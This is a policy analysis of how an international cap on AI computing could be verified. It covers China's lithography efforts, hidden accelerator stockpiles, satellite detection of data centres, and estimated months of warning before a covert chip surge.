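The second premise, that only a few suppliers make the necessary machines, depends on nobody else learning to make them. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes the most serious known attempt, an EUV prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The team, which included former ASML engineers, finished it in early 2025. The public learned of it about ten months later, on 17 December 2025, the date of Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). By then, the government programme behind it was about six years old.

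The machine was a long way from production. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. According to Reuters, the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Its main weakness was the optics, because the researchers could not obtain mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

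News since then has been mixed:

- In July 2026 China began producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use, as Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports.
- In September the Financial Times reported that the leading Chinese DUV machine contains Zeiss lenses of a type sold only to ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*.
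- In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production.

Huawei's Richard Yu told journalists on 29 September that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026).

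Most outside experts think China will need much longer than its targets suggest. 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (2026) reports that in November ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put China's advanced chip technology 10 to 15 years behind. *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026) reports a senior Zeiss manager's estimate of about 15 years. Both companies have a commercial reason to describe the gap as wide, since that suggests export controls are already strict enough. The experts quoted in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) have less at stake but also doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. They suspect that Chinese institutions publicise prototypes partly to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

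"Viable" here means good enough for a commercial chipmaker, which is a higher standard than a treaty-breaker needs. Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that a state could not use a method just because companies avoid it when it costs more. ASML's machines needed roughly 250 watts of EUV light to print about 125 wafers an hour. If speed scaled in proportion to power, a 15-watt machine would print seven or eight an hour, which no commercial chipmaker would accept. By the earlier rough estimate, it would still support about 65,000 processors a year, and ten such machines would support 650,000. This assumes that the optics and the rest of the machine work as well as ASML's, which they do not. The calculation therefore shows only that low power alone would not rule out a surge.

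DUV is the more immediate problem for the second premise. A state that can make 7-nanometre processors with DUV, as China can, could have a surge without EUV. If it used domestic immersion machines, they wouldn't appear in ASML's order book or Dutch export statistics.

New toolmakers may still depend on established suppliers, so inspectors could track lenses and mirrors as well as complete machines. If the Financial Times is right about the lenses, the Chinese DUV machine depends on Zeiss, a German company. But Zeiss supplied the lenses only to ASML, and they apparently ended up in a rival's machine, so inspectors would have to keep tracking them after the first sale.

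A new tool industry takes years to build. Even on the project's own schedule, the Shenzhen prototype won't print its first working chips until between 2028 and 2030, and ASML needed many years to get from working machines to mass production. The second premise therefore probably holds for EUV until the early 2030s at least. Scher and Thiergart cautioned in 2024 that highly capable AI systems might help a state find other ways to make chips, and that caveat deserves more weight now than it did then.

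### Secrecy and shrinking disclosure

Outsiders are losing some of the public information that the third premise depends on. ASML no longer publishes its bookings. SMIC stopped reporting its sales by process, and in 2023 it removed its 14-nanometre process from its website. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had stopped publishing hundreds of data series. Most of these had nothing to do with chips, so a missing statistic is usually poor evidence that someone is hiding a surge.

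The loss of public information mainly affects market analysts and open-source researchers. Foreign suppliers, customs services and intelligence agencies still have their own sources, and supplier reports to inspectors could replace much of what the public has lost.

The Shenzhen project shows how well a state can keep a secret. According to Reuters, even people inside the compound did not know some of their colleagues' real names, and few Huawei employees knew the scope of the company's chip work. So outsiders could not rely on staff records, professional contacts or gossip between teams.

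Even so, some signs were public. A group led by ASML's former head of light-source technology filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 a state optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. ASML employees in the Netherlands said that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Anyone who put these together could have guessed that China was working hard on EUV, which its government hardly denied, but could not have known that a prototype was running.

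People eventually talked, as defenders of the third premise would expect. A project with thousands of engineers is hard to keep secret, and Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. A treaty could protect and reward people who come forward, which might reveal such a project sooner.

The faster a state can complete a surge, the more likely it is to finish before other governments accept that it is happening. Suppose that news of a surge took ten months to leak, as it did with the finished prototype, and that governments needed another three months to accept it. A state that lacked a building, machines and a packaging line would have a breakout time of 37 months, so other governments would still have 24 months before it finished. A state with idle lines and all its parts would have a breakout time of 11 months, so it would have all its accelerators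 two months before other governments were convinced. It would also have fewer people to keep quiet, because most of its engineers would be doing their usual jobs.

### The surprise at Huawei's 2023 phone

On 29 August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. US export controls were meant to keep SMIC from making chips that advanced. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, later told Congress that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale".

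The technical evidence was at least a year old:

| Date | Public sign | Months before the phone |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, writes that 7-nanometre development is complete | 32 |
| July 2022 | TechInsights finds a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine | 13 |
| July 2023 | Research firms tell Reuters that Huawei will return to 5G phones that year with SMIC's help | 1 |

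The officials had some reason to doubt what the mining chip meant. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is

Y = e^(−A × d)

where A is the chip's area and d is the number of defects per unit of area. Large chips suffer far more from a poor process than small ones. The mining chip was only about 20 square millimetres, and the table compares it with the phone processor and the processor in Huawei's Ascend 910B.

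| Chip | Area | Working chips at 1 defect per cm² | Working chips at 1 defect per 4 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chip | 20 mm² | 82% | 95% |
| Phone processor | 107 mm² | 34% | 77% |
| Accelerator processor | 665 mm² | 0.1% | 19% |

Both processes could have made the mining chip at a profit, but only the second could have made accelerators in large numbers. The chip showed that SMIC had a 7-nanometre process but gave almost no evidence of how good that process was. It was a mistake to treat the lack of evidence for large-scale production as evidence against it, because nobody outside SMIC could have counted its wafers.

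The same thing could easily happen under a treaty. An analyst might report that a fab had made a few hundred forbidden processors, and officials might reply that this was a research project. Because that explanation would often be correct, officials could easily accept it by mistake in a case that mattered.

Defenders of the fourth premise can fairly say that the specialists read the evidence correctly and the officials were slow to accept it. They can also say that the question was harder than it would be under a treaty. In 2022 and 2023, observers had to judge whether a legal activity might grow into something worrying. Under a cap, making any undeclared accelerators would be a violation. Inspectors inside the fab could also count wafers and working chips, which would have settled the argument about scale within weeks.

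Observers also make the opposite mistake. A day after the news about the Shenzhen prototype, van Gerven (2025) dismissed it in *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, arguing that a machine that emits EUV light is very far from one that makes chips. Reuters' sources had compared the project to the Manhattan Project. Neither reading is absurd, and a government that wanted to delay its decision could have quoted either.

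In June 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that Washington believed one of their EUV machines could be operating in China, according to Gore-Langton (2026), *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, and that nobody could move a 180-tonne machine unnoticed, let alone run it without ASML's servicing. US officials declined to show their evidence because it was sensitive. ASML's shares fell after the accusation, and the public could not tell whether the company had lost track of one of its 340 machines.

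This was a yes-or-no question about one very large machine, and the two sides were a company and a government that had worked together on export controls for years. Two rivals arguing about a hidden packaging line would find it much harder to agree. A treaty could let inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, and other governments could at least learn something from a refusal. The Chemical Weapons Convention has given its members the right to demand such visits since 1997, but no member is known to have used that right.

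## Detecting the use of stockpiled accelerators

A state that already has an unmonitored stockpile of finished accelerators does not need lithography machines, packaging or HBM, so suppliers would have nothing to report. Stored accelerators use no electricity and give off no heat. By a rough estimate, one large warehouse could hold 300,000 of them in 37,500 boxed servers.

Observers might notice that accelerators are missing from sales records or declarations, possibly years before a state uses them. If they don't, they have to wait until the state runs the accelerators, which is easier to detect because a running cluster needs a building, cooling equipment, a great deal of electricity and staff, some of whom may talk.

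### How many accelerators have a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million accelerators worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

An untraced accelerator usually belongs to an owner who publishes little. If a university bought 500 accelerators through a reseller, they could easily go untraced, as could those of a small cloud company with no public accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could probably trace many of the untraced accelerators, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

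The limit is uncertain, partly because the total is an estimate. An error of 2% would be 400,000 accelerators, more than the 300,000 in the earlier examples. Traced accelerators can also end up in a stockpile, because a government can order a company on its territory to hand over hardware that every database lists under the company's name.

Knowing who owns an accelerator does not reveal which building it is in. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered over 500 systems, an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. Coverage has since improved. Epoch AI estimates that, as of 3 December 2026, its database of located data centres covers 46% of the world's AI computing power (90% confidence interval: 30–79%). The database mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and its coverage is best in the United States, so much of the rest is probably in places that nobody has searched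 thoroughly.

Sellers know how many accelerators they shipped, to whom and usually with which serial numbers. If a treaty made sellers hand over these records and made owners declare what they held, inspectors could match the two unit by unit. Accelerators that appeared only in the sellers' records would have been scrapped, lost, resold, smuggled or hidden, and inspectors would have to work out which.

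### What smuggling reveals about sales records

Smuggling to China tests how reliable such records are when people try to evade them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power left no public trace.

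According to CNAS (2025), most of the Chinese chip smugglers whom reporters interviewed worked with several distributors, used shell companies abroad, and disguised shipments, for example by labelling them as tea or toys. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

Public records can reveal some of this trade in detail. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips within larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. But 56 chips is a tiny share of Epoch AI's estimate, and these purchases were visible because they appear in government records, where a secret military project would not publish its contracts.

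Smugglers have to deceive the seller and at least one customs service, while a government that diverts accelerators from its own companies has to falsify only the declarations. The gap in the records could therefore be harder to find than in smuggling cases.

### Catching a diversion at the start

US authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments they thought were likely to be diverted to China, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. A tracker can reveal a diversion within days, but the authorities used them only in selected shipments under investigation, and a careful smuggler can search for them.

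Under a treaty, inspectors would find it much easier to track accelerators that owners had already declared. If a state removed some from a declared data centre without the 14 days' notice that the draft by Scher and colleagues requires, cameras could show this the same day. If the cameras failed, inspectors could still discover that the accelerators were missing when they checked the next register update, at most 90 days later.

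Accelerators that a state set aside before the treaty began would be hard to detect because inspectors would have no initial count to compare with. They would have to reconstruct one from old sales records, resellers' files and interviews. This would probably work best in the first year or two, before companies delete records and the people who moved the hardware change jobs.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search for stockpiled accelerators has to succeed only once. If every new accelerator goes straight to a monitored site, the hidden stock cannot grow, and inspectors only have to find what existed when the treaty began. A production surge, by contrast, could start in any year of the treaty.

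### What a running data centre looks like

Once a state installs its stockpiled accelerators, observers can look for the data centres that house them. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images by their combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. It often learns the rough location from news reports or company announcements, then searches the area for likely buildings. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it recognised them because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

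A secret project would make no announcements, and it could do without some of these features. A training run can save its progress every few hours and restart after a power cut, so it doesn't strictly need backup generators. Substations can also look different, and in China they are often inside a plain rectangular building. Cooling is the hardest feature to do without, because nearly all the electricity accelerators use turns into heat.

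Even cooling equipment can be hard to see. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as accelerators draw more power in less space.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that analysts can identify a data centre's main features at a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. It concentrates on sites of at least 50–100 megawatts (MW), because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings or in cities and may lack clear features. Satellites cannot see the accelerators. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images are therefore of limited use for tracking computing power, since they reveal little about the number or type of chips at a site. That objection matters less for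 finding a hidden site than for measuring a declared one, because an observer who finds an undeclared 100 MW data centre can ask for an inspection without knowing which chips are inside.

### The 10 MW threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. They rely on a classifier, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that identifies data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. A single site of 0.5 or 1.2 MW may not matter much to a treaty, but 3.2 MW could power about 3,000 H100s.

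This is thin evidence for a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total number of sites in the sample, which makes a perfect score hard to interpret. If the sample had included 30 large sites, a program that missed 10% of such sites would have had about a 4% chance of finding all 30. Four misses are also too few to show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection starts to fail. The sites' owners were presumably not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

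A search needs a low false-positive rate as well as a high detection rate. If a country has 100,000 large buildings and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 buildings, mostly by buying sharper images or asking for visits.

The physical reason to expect a threshold is stronger than the test. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5–10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Smaller clusters can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings, as the table shows.

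| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres worldwide of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a shipping container | 10,000–30,000 |

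The last column uses a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim. The estimate probably leaves out many Chinese and private company sites, and the boom since then has added more. Even so, inspectors could plausibly check every data centre above 10 MW if governments let them in, though they could not check every building with a few chillers on its roof.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Unlike offices and shops, data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A state could claim that a cluster of 50,000 accelerators was a mine, and its electricity use would fit the claim. Outsiders would also need the power company's cooperation to see the records, which a cheating government would block.

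### Deliberate hiding

A state expecting satellite surveillance could put its accelerators in a working factory that already had cooling towers and a large substation, such as a steelworks or a chemical plant. It could also cool them with river water carried through buried pipes, or install them underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

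To run 300,000 H100-equivalents, a state would need about 300 MW. It could divide them among 30 sites of 10,000 each, but if each site independently had a 20% chance of discovery, the chance that all 30 would stay hidden would be about 0.1%. With 300 sites of 1,000 each and a 1% chance of discovery at each, it would be about 5%. Splitting the stockpile therefore helps only if it makes each site much harder to find. It might, because a site with 1,000 accelerators could easily pass for an ordinary company's data centre. Discovering one such site would also not reveal the other 299.

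Distance also slows training, because accelerators exchange data constantly and the links between buildings are slower than those within one. Newer methods let separate groups train their own copies of a model and combine their changes only occasionally. Researchers used one such method to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 20 linked groups of machines. Covenant-72B is far below the frontier, and nobody seems to have shown publicly that the method works as well with hundreds of sites and a much larger model. A state would also have to lay or rent data links between its sites, and signals intelligence might detect the traffic.

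The state also risks exposure by people who work on the project. By rough estimate, a 300 MW project would need a few hundred staff to install and run the hardware, and perhaps as many researchers. Several hidden sites would need more guards and technicians than one. Informants could reveal a site that satellites would miss, but perhaps only after many months, as happened with China's EUV prototype.

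A strict treaty could make the use of stockpiled accelerators easier to detect. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) notes that the technical tools for checking what a cluster is computing are not ready. A pause on training that began today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. If the large AI data centres were off, there would be far fewer innocent reasons for a building to need 50 MW of electricity and a field of cooling towers.

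### Plan A's estimates

The most detailed public estimates for a hidden stockpile come from *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040. *Plan A* recommends this deal but does not forecast it, though it does predict the effects that would follow.

Under the plan, the two countries would move nearly all existing accelerators to data centres that each side could audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the authors expect to locate 98.5% of them. Most would be in data centres too large to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC.

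The remaining 1.5% could still be a large number of accelerators. It is about 300,000 of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, as many as in the earlier examples. In the scenario, the covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That is 0.25% of the world total, but it would be 1.5% of China's accelerators if China held 33 million.

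One estimate puts the chance that such a project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. Expert-level here means at least matching top human experts at nearly all mental work. The same source puts the chance that the deal itself would collapse or seriously weaken by then much higher, at around 50%.

The 10% does not mean that inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding the project. The project could also stay hidden and simply be too slow. Scott Alexander puts the time it would need for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, at over a decade. The main assumptions behind this are:

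- The project has about 30 times less computing power than a leading AI company had before the deal, even if the state planned the diversion well in advance.
- It gets no new accelerators after the deal begins.
- It cannot secretly use the legal expert-level AIs for its research, because inspectors monitor what those AIs do.
- Progress depends heavily on computing power, and the legal projects improve mainly by using more of it, so they publish fewer new algorithms that a covert project could copy.
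- Detection improves over the 2030s, partly through better lie detectors and ways to check data centres without exposing their secrets.

Critics doubt most of all that a covert project would progress so slowly. In the AI Futures Project's own scenario without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after the deal would take full effect. Critics ask why a covert project would need more than ten years to do that last year of work, especially when the plan makes all AI research public. The AI Futures Project replies that the covert project would have far less computing power. If speed were strictly proportional to computing power, a project with one-thirtieth as much would need 30 years to do one year of work. The estimate of ten-odd years therefore already assumes that better algorithms would help a good deal, and it is very sensitive to how much they help.

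Another objection is that somebody might discover a much more efficient kind of AI that needs few accelerators. One argument that this is unlikely is that researchers have long looked for brain-like designs without success. Their failure is reasonable evidence about what human researchers can find, but weaker evidence about what could be found in a decade when millions of expert-level AIs would be doing research.

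The 98.5% figure is also uncertain. Public researchers have located about half of the world's AI computing power, and the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China is more than five times the lower end. Governments should do much better, because they could demand records that researchers never see. But no government has tried to count another country's accelerators in this way, and a state that meant to cheat would have until 2029 to prepare.

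Inspectors would have two advantages. Accelerators wear out, and the covert project could not replace them. If 5% failed each year, a stockpile of 500,000 would shrink to about 300,000 in ten years. A state that used its secret AI to build factories or weapons would also be easier to notice.

The estimates would not apply directly to a treaty that stopped AI progress. In Plan A, everyone has access to expert-level AI by the mid-2030s, so a covert project starts far behind the legal ones. If the legal projects stopped advancing, even 100,000 hidden accelerators could eventually put a state in the lead.

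### How long it takes to put a stockpile to use

The time a state needs to put stockpiled accelerators to use depends mostly on whether it has a suitable building. Installation now takes four to five months, or one month if Nvidia reaches its goal. Epoch AI allows more time when a site's cooling or power is not ready.

An organisation with money and legal access to accelerators may still lack a suitable building. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies had not set aside enough money in past years for facilities that could house the latest chips. Nvidia's newest servers need liquid cooling and much more power per rack than older government data centres can supply, so a stockpile of older accelerators would be easier to install.

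Converting a factory can be quick. In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 H100s in 122 days, by its own account, and doubled the number in another 92 days. It got some of its electricity from gas turbines beside the building. In 2025 an environmental group flew a thermal camera over the site and reported 33 turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. A foreign state would not allow such a flight, and thermal images from satellites are much less sharp.

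The training run follows installation, and Epoch AI uses 100 days as the length of a very large one. In that time, 300,000 H100-equivalents running at half their theoretical speed could perform about 2.6 × 10^27 operations, which is 2,600 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They would pass that limit within the first hour. Observers therefore have no realistic chance of catching the cluster before then, but they could still catch it before it finishes training a frontier model.

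The table combines these times. The figures for a converted factory and a new building are rough estimates that assume the government gives the project priority for electricity.

| Where the accelerators are when the state decides | Until the cluster runs | Until a 100-day run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in a hidden data centre | Days | 3–4 months |
| In storage, with a prepared building | 1–5 months | 4–8 months |
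| In storage, with a factory to convert | 4–8 months | 7–11 months |
| In storage, with no building | 12–18 months | 15–21 months |

These times could be too short, because developers usually run months of smaller experiments before a large training run and train the model further afterwards. They could also be too long, because if inspectors stop a run on day 60, the state can copy the partly trained model and finish training it elsewhere. A state that had kept or stolen a powerful model could skip training and use its accelerators to run many copies of the model from the first day.

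### When each method could notice

| Method | Earliest point at which it could notice |
|---|---|
| Trackers, cameras and counts of declared accelerators | From the same day to about 90 days after a diversion |
| Matching sales records with declarations | The start of the treaty, possibly years before use |
| Permits and satellite images of land clearing | 12–18 months before the cluster runs, for a new building only |
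| Satellite images of new cooling and power equipment | One to several months before the cluster runs |
| Heat and electricity use | The last few weeks before the cluster runs, during testing |
| Staff and informants | Any time, or never |

A new data centre is about as easy to see as a new fab. A factory converted into a data centre, like a converted fab, has far fewer visible signs, and an analyst would need a reason to look at it. An existing hidden data centre might not change on the outside when the accelerators are installed.

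Heat and electricity use give the least warning. They reveal almost nothing until the state switches on the accelerators, and by then the training run may be only weeks from starting or already under way. An observer who compared monthly electricity figures could lose a third of the 100 days waiting for the first full month of data.

Matching sales records can work much earlier because it does not depend on what the state does with its accelerators. If inspectors found 300,000 accelerators missing when the treaty began, they could look for them before the state installed and used them. They would not know how long they had, however, since a stockpile can stay in a warehouse for years and then be running within a few months. If the first count missed the accelerators, later inspections of declared sites would not reveal them, and observers would have to rely on spotting the building that housed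 them or hearing from someone who worked there.

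## How many months of warning each case gives

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months of warning the signs of a production surge would give. Such an estimate would depend mainly on how long a state would need to make AI chips in secret from various starting points. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this as an open question, along with the same question about covert data centres.

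The warning times below are therefore new, rough estimates. They come from applying the earlier formula, W = L + Q/r − D, to the lead times from previous sections and to delays that are partly guesses, so a difference of two or three months between cases means little.

### The size and speed of the surge

Let Q be 500,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so Q was about 3% of the total. That much hardware, running at half its theoretical speed, could perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, ten times what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 3, a leading model of early 2025.

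Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents, or 44,000 a month, and would have needed 11 months to reach Q at that rate. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million and would have needed about two weeks. The tables use Huawei's rate for r because a state that already controlled output on Nvidia's scale would hardly need a surge.

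Breakout here ends when all 500,000 accelerators are running, since they are of no use until they are installed. This adds about four months of installation to L, which is fast. xAI took about that long in Memphis, but Epoch AI notes that 16 months would usually count as very impressive for a project like that. A state that is making accelerators can prepare the data centre while the fab works, whereas a state with a stockpile may have to start on the building after its decision. If breakout means having a trained model, every warning time below is about three months longer.

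### Warning during a boom

Suppose that the cap is new, factories still make many accelerators for monitored sites, order books look as they did in late 2026, and suppliers do not yet report to inspectors. Once a sign has appeared, governments take between three and 13 months to accept it. The lower figure is a guess based on earlier examples, and the upper figure is how long the evidence of SMIC's 7-nanometre process had been public when Huawei's phone surprised Washington.

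| Case | First visible sign | L | Q/r | D | Warning (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fab | Cleared land, month 0 | 34 | 11 | 21–31 | 14 to 24 |
| New machines in an existing building | Machines in customs data, month 14 | 24 | 11 | 17–27 | 8 to 18 |
| Restarted or diverted lines | HBM in export figures, month 6 | 12 | 11 | 12–22 | 1 to 11 |
| Hidden stockpile | New cooling and power equipment, month 2 | 4 | 0 | 5–23, or never | −19 to −1 |

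D sometimes starts after the first visible sign. Cleared land is weak evidence when about 40 other fabs are under construction, so D in the top row starts at the first machine deliveries, in month 18. For diverted lines, it starts in month 9, because an analyst needs about three months of unusual HBM figures. The stockpile row includes up to ten months for news to leak, as with China's EUV prototype.

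Even ten months could be optimistic for a stockpile. In September 2026, C4ADS documented 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that smugglers had diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Some of those diversions therefore took well over two years to become public.

The warning times for a new fab and for new machines overlap considerably. Even a fab that anyone can photograph gives less warning than a machine order if governments take the order seriously and nobody takes the fab seriously.

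A boom helps observers in one way, because a state that diverts capacity from full production lines has to take it from customers, who would notice. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 but have run near or above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance.

The loss would be large at SMIC. Making 44,000 H100-equivalents a month with Huawei's two-processor design takes about 110,000 working processors. At 12 working processors per wafer, that is roughly 9,200 wafers a month, or 15% of the 60,000 a month that SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated for SMIC's advanced lines in 2026. Phone makers would complain within weeks unless their government told them not to.

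### Warning under a long-standing cap

Now suppose the cap has held for ten years. Few firms order equipment for accelerators, and suppliers' reports of new orders reach inspectors by month 2. An undeclared order is itself a violation, so governments need only three to six months to accept what it means (another guess).

| Case | Sign that starts the clock | D | Warning (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
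| New fab | Construction, recognised in months 3–12 | 6–18 | 27 to 39 |
| New machines in an existing building | Supplier's report, month 2 | 5–8 | 27 to 30 |
| Restarted or diverted lines | HBM maker's report, month 2 | 5–8 | 15 to 18 |
| Hidden stockpile | Cooling equipment or power use, months 2–4 | 5–10, or never | −6 to −1 |

The factory cases gain between seven and 19 months of warning, mostly from the suppliers' reports and less from the quiet market. If inspectors still had to wait for customs data ten years into a cap, new machines would give 15 to 18 months of warning, no more than the best case in a boom.

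A quiet market helps more with false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one surge begins every ten years and that firms place 200 suspicious-looking orders a year in a boom but five under the old cap. The chance that a given suspicious order belongs to a surge is then about 1 in 2,000 in the boom and 1 in 50 under the cap.

Observers then learn something ten times as likely in a surge as otherwise, for example that the buyer can't say which building a machine is for. The chance of a surge rises to 0.5% in the boom and about 17% under the cap. In the earlier example, asking for an inspection made sense above roughly 5%, so observers would ask for one under the cap but not in the boom.

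Ordinary orders in a boom are large as well as numerous. CNAS (2025) reports that SMIC and other Chinese firms bought $38 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024. A new fab for 9,200 wafers a month would cost very roughly $5.5 billion, based on what TSMC first planned to pay in Arizona. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's fab network alone to spend more than that, $7.3 billion, on foreign equipment.

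How many legitimate orders remain in the market depends on the treaty. Scher and colleagues would let monitored production continue and ban it completely only if monitoring failed. A ban would remove nearly all legitimate orders.

A long quiet period can also reduce the warning. Nobody misses the output of a line that has stood idle for years. Governments that haven't had a real alarm in a decade may cut the inspectors' budget, and the warning would then be shorter than the three to six months in the table.

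### Inputs that change the order

The warning shrinks from top to bottom in both tables, but this ranking is not very robust. The changes below all apply to the long-standing cap.

| Change | Case | Warning before | Warning after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matches Nvidia's in late 2025 | Diverted lines | 15 to 18 | 4 to 8 |
| The state has HBM and substrates in stock, no inspectors are in the fab, and news leaks after ten months | Diverted lines | 15 to 18 | 4 to 7 |
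| The state must first construct a data centre, which takes 16 months | Stockpile | −6 to −1 | 0 to 11 |
| Inspectors find that accelerators are missing a year before the decision | Stockpile | −6 to −1 | 16 |

D is negative only in the last row. Other governments already know about the missing accelerators when the state decides to use them, so a hidden stockpile gives as much warning as diverted lines. But those governments would not know that the 16 months had started.

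In its model of smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists notice between 10% and 80% of diverted accelerators, with a median of 25%. Catching a repeat smuggler also exposes his earlier shipments, so a stockpile that a state bought through a few large dealers is more likely to be discovered than one it built from hundreds of small purchases.

The production rate is the input most likely to change the ranking, because a state that diverts existing lines could have far more capacity than a new fab would provide. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. Even 10 million a year would provide about 330,000 H100-equivalents a month, enough to reach Q in six weeks. China could not approach that rate without far more HBM than it can make, so in practice its HBM stockpile would determine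 r.

The tables leave out the case in which a country that hosts large declared clusters expels the inspectors and takes over the hardware, because this requires neither a production surge nor secrecy. In July 2025 Epoch AI projected that a US national project could command about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, or 54 times Q, by pooling companies' accelerators. Factory signs are of little use against such a country, but they matter for states whose declared hardware is too small for what they want to do.

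### A stockpile and a surge together

A state may already have hidden accelerators, but fewer than Q. If its stockpile had worn down from 500,000 to 300,000, as in the earlier example, it would need 200,000 more to get back to Q. Producing them on diverted lines would take about four and a half months, instead of the 11 needed to produce all of Q. Under the long-standing cap, the warning would fall from 15–18 months to roughly 8–12.

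New output takes a long time to match the stockpile. If the stockpile contains S accelerators, an equal number of new ones is running after L + S/r months. For S = 300,000, that is 12 + 6.8, or about 19 months.

The new accelerators take even longer to catch up in total work done, because the stockpiled ones have been running since month 4. By month t, the stockpiled accelerators have done S(t − 4) accelerator-months of work and the new ones have done r(t − 12)²/2. With S = 300,000, the two totals are equal at about month 31.

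| Hidden stockpile (H100-equivalents) | New output matches it in number | New output matches it in work done |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Month 19 | Month 31 |
| 660,000 | Month 27 | Month 49 |
| 1.5 million | Month 46 | Month 87 |

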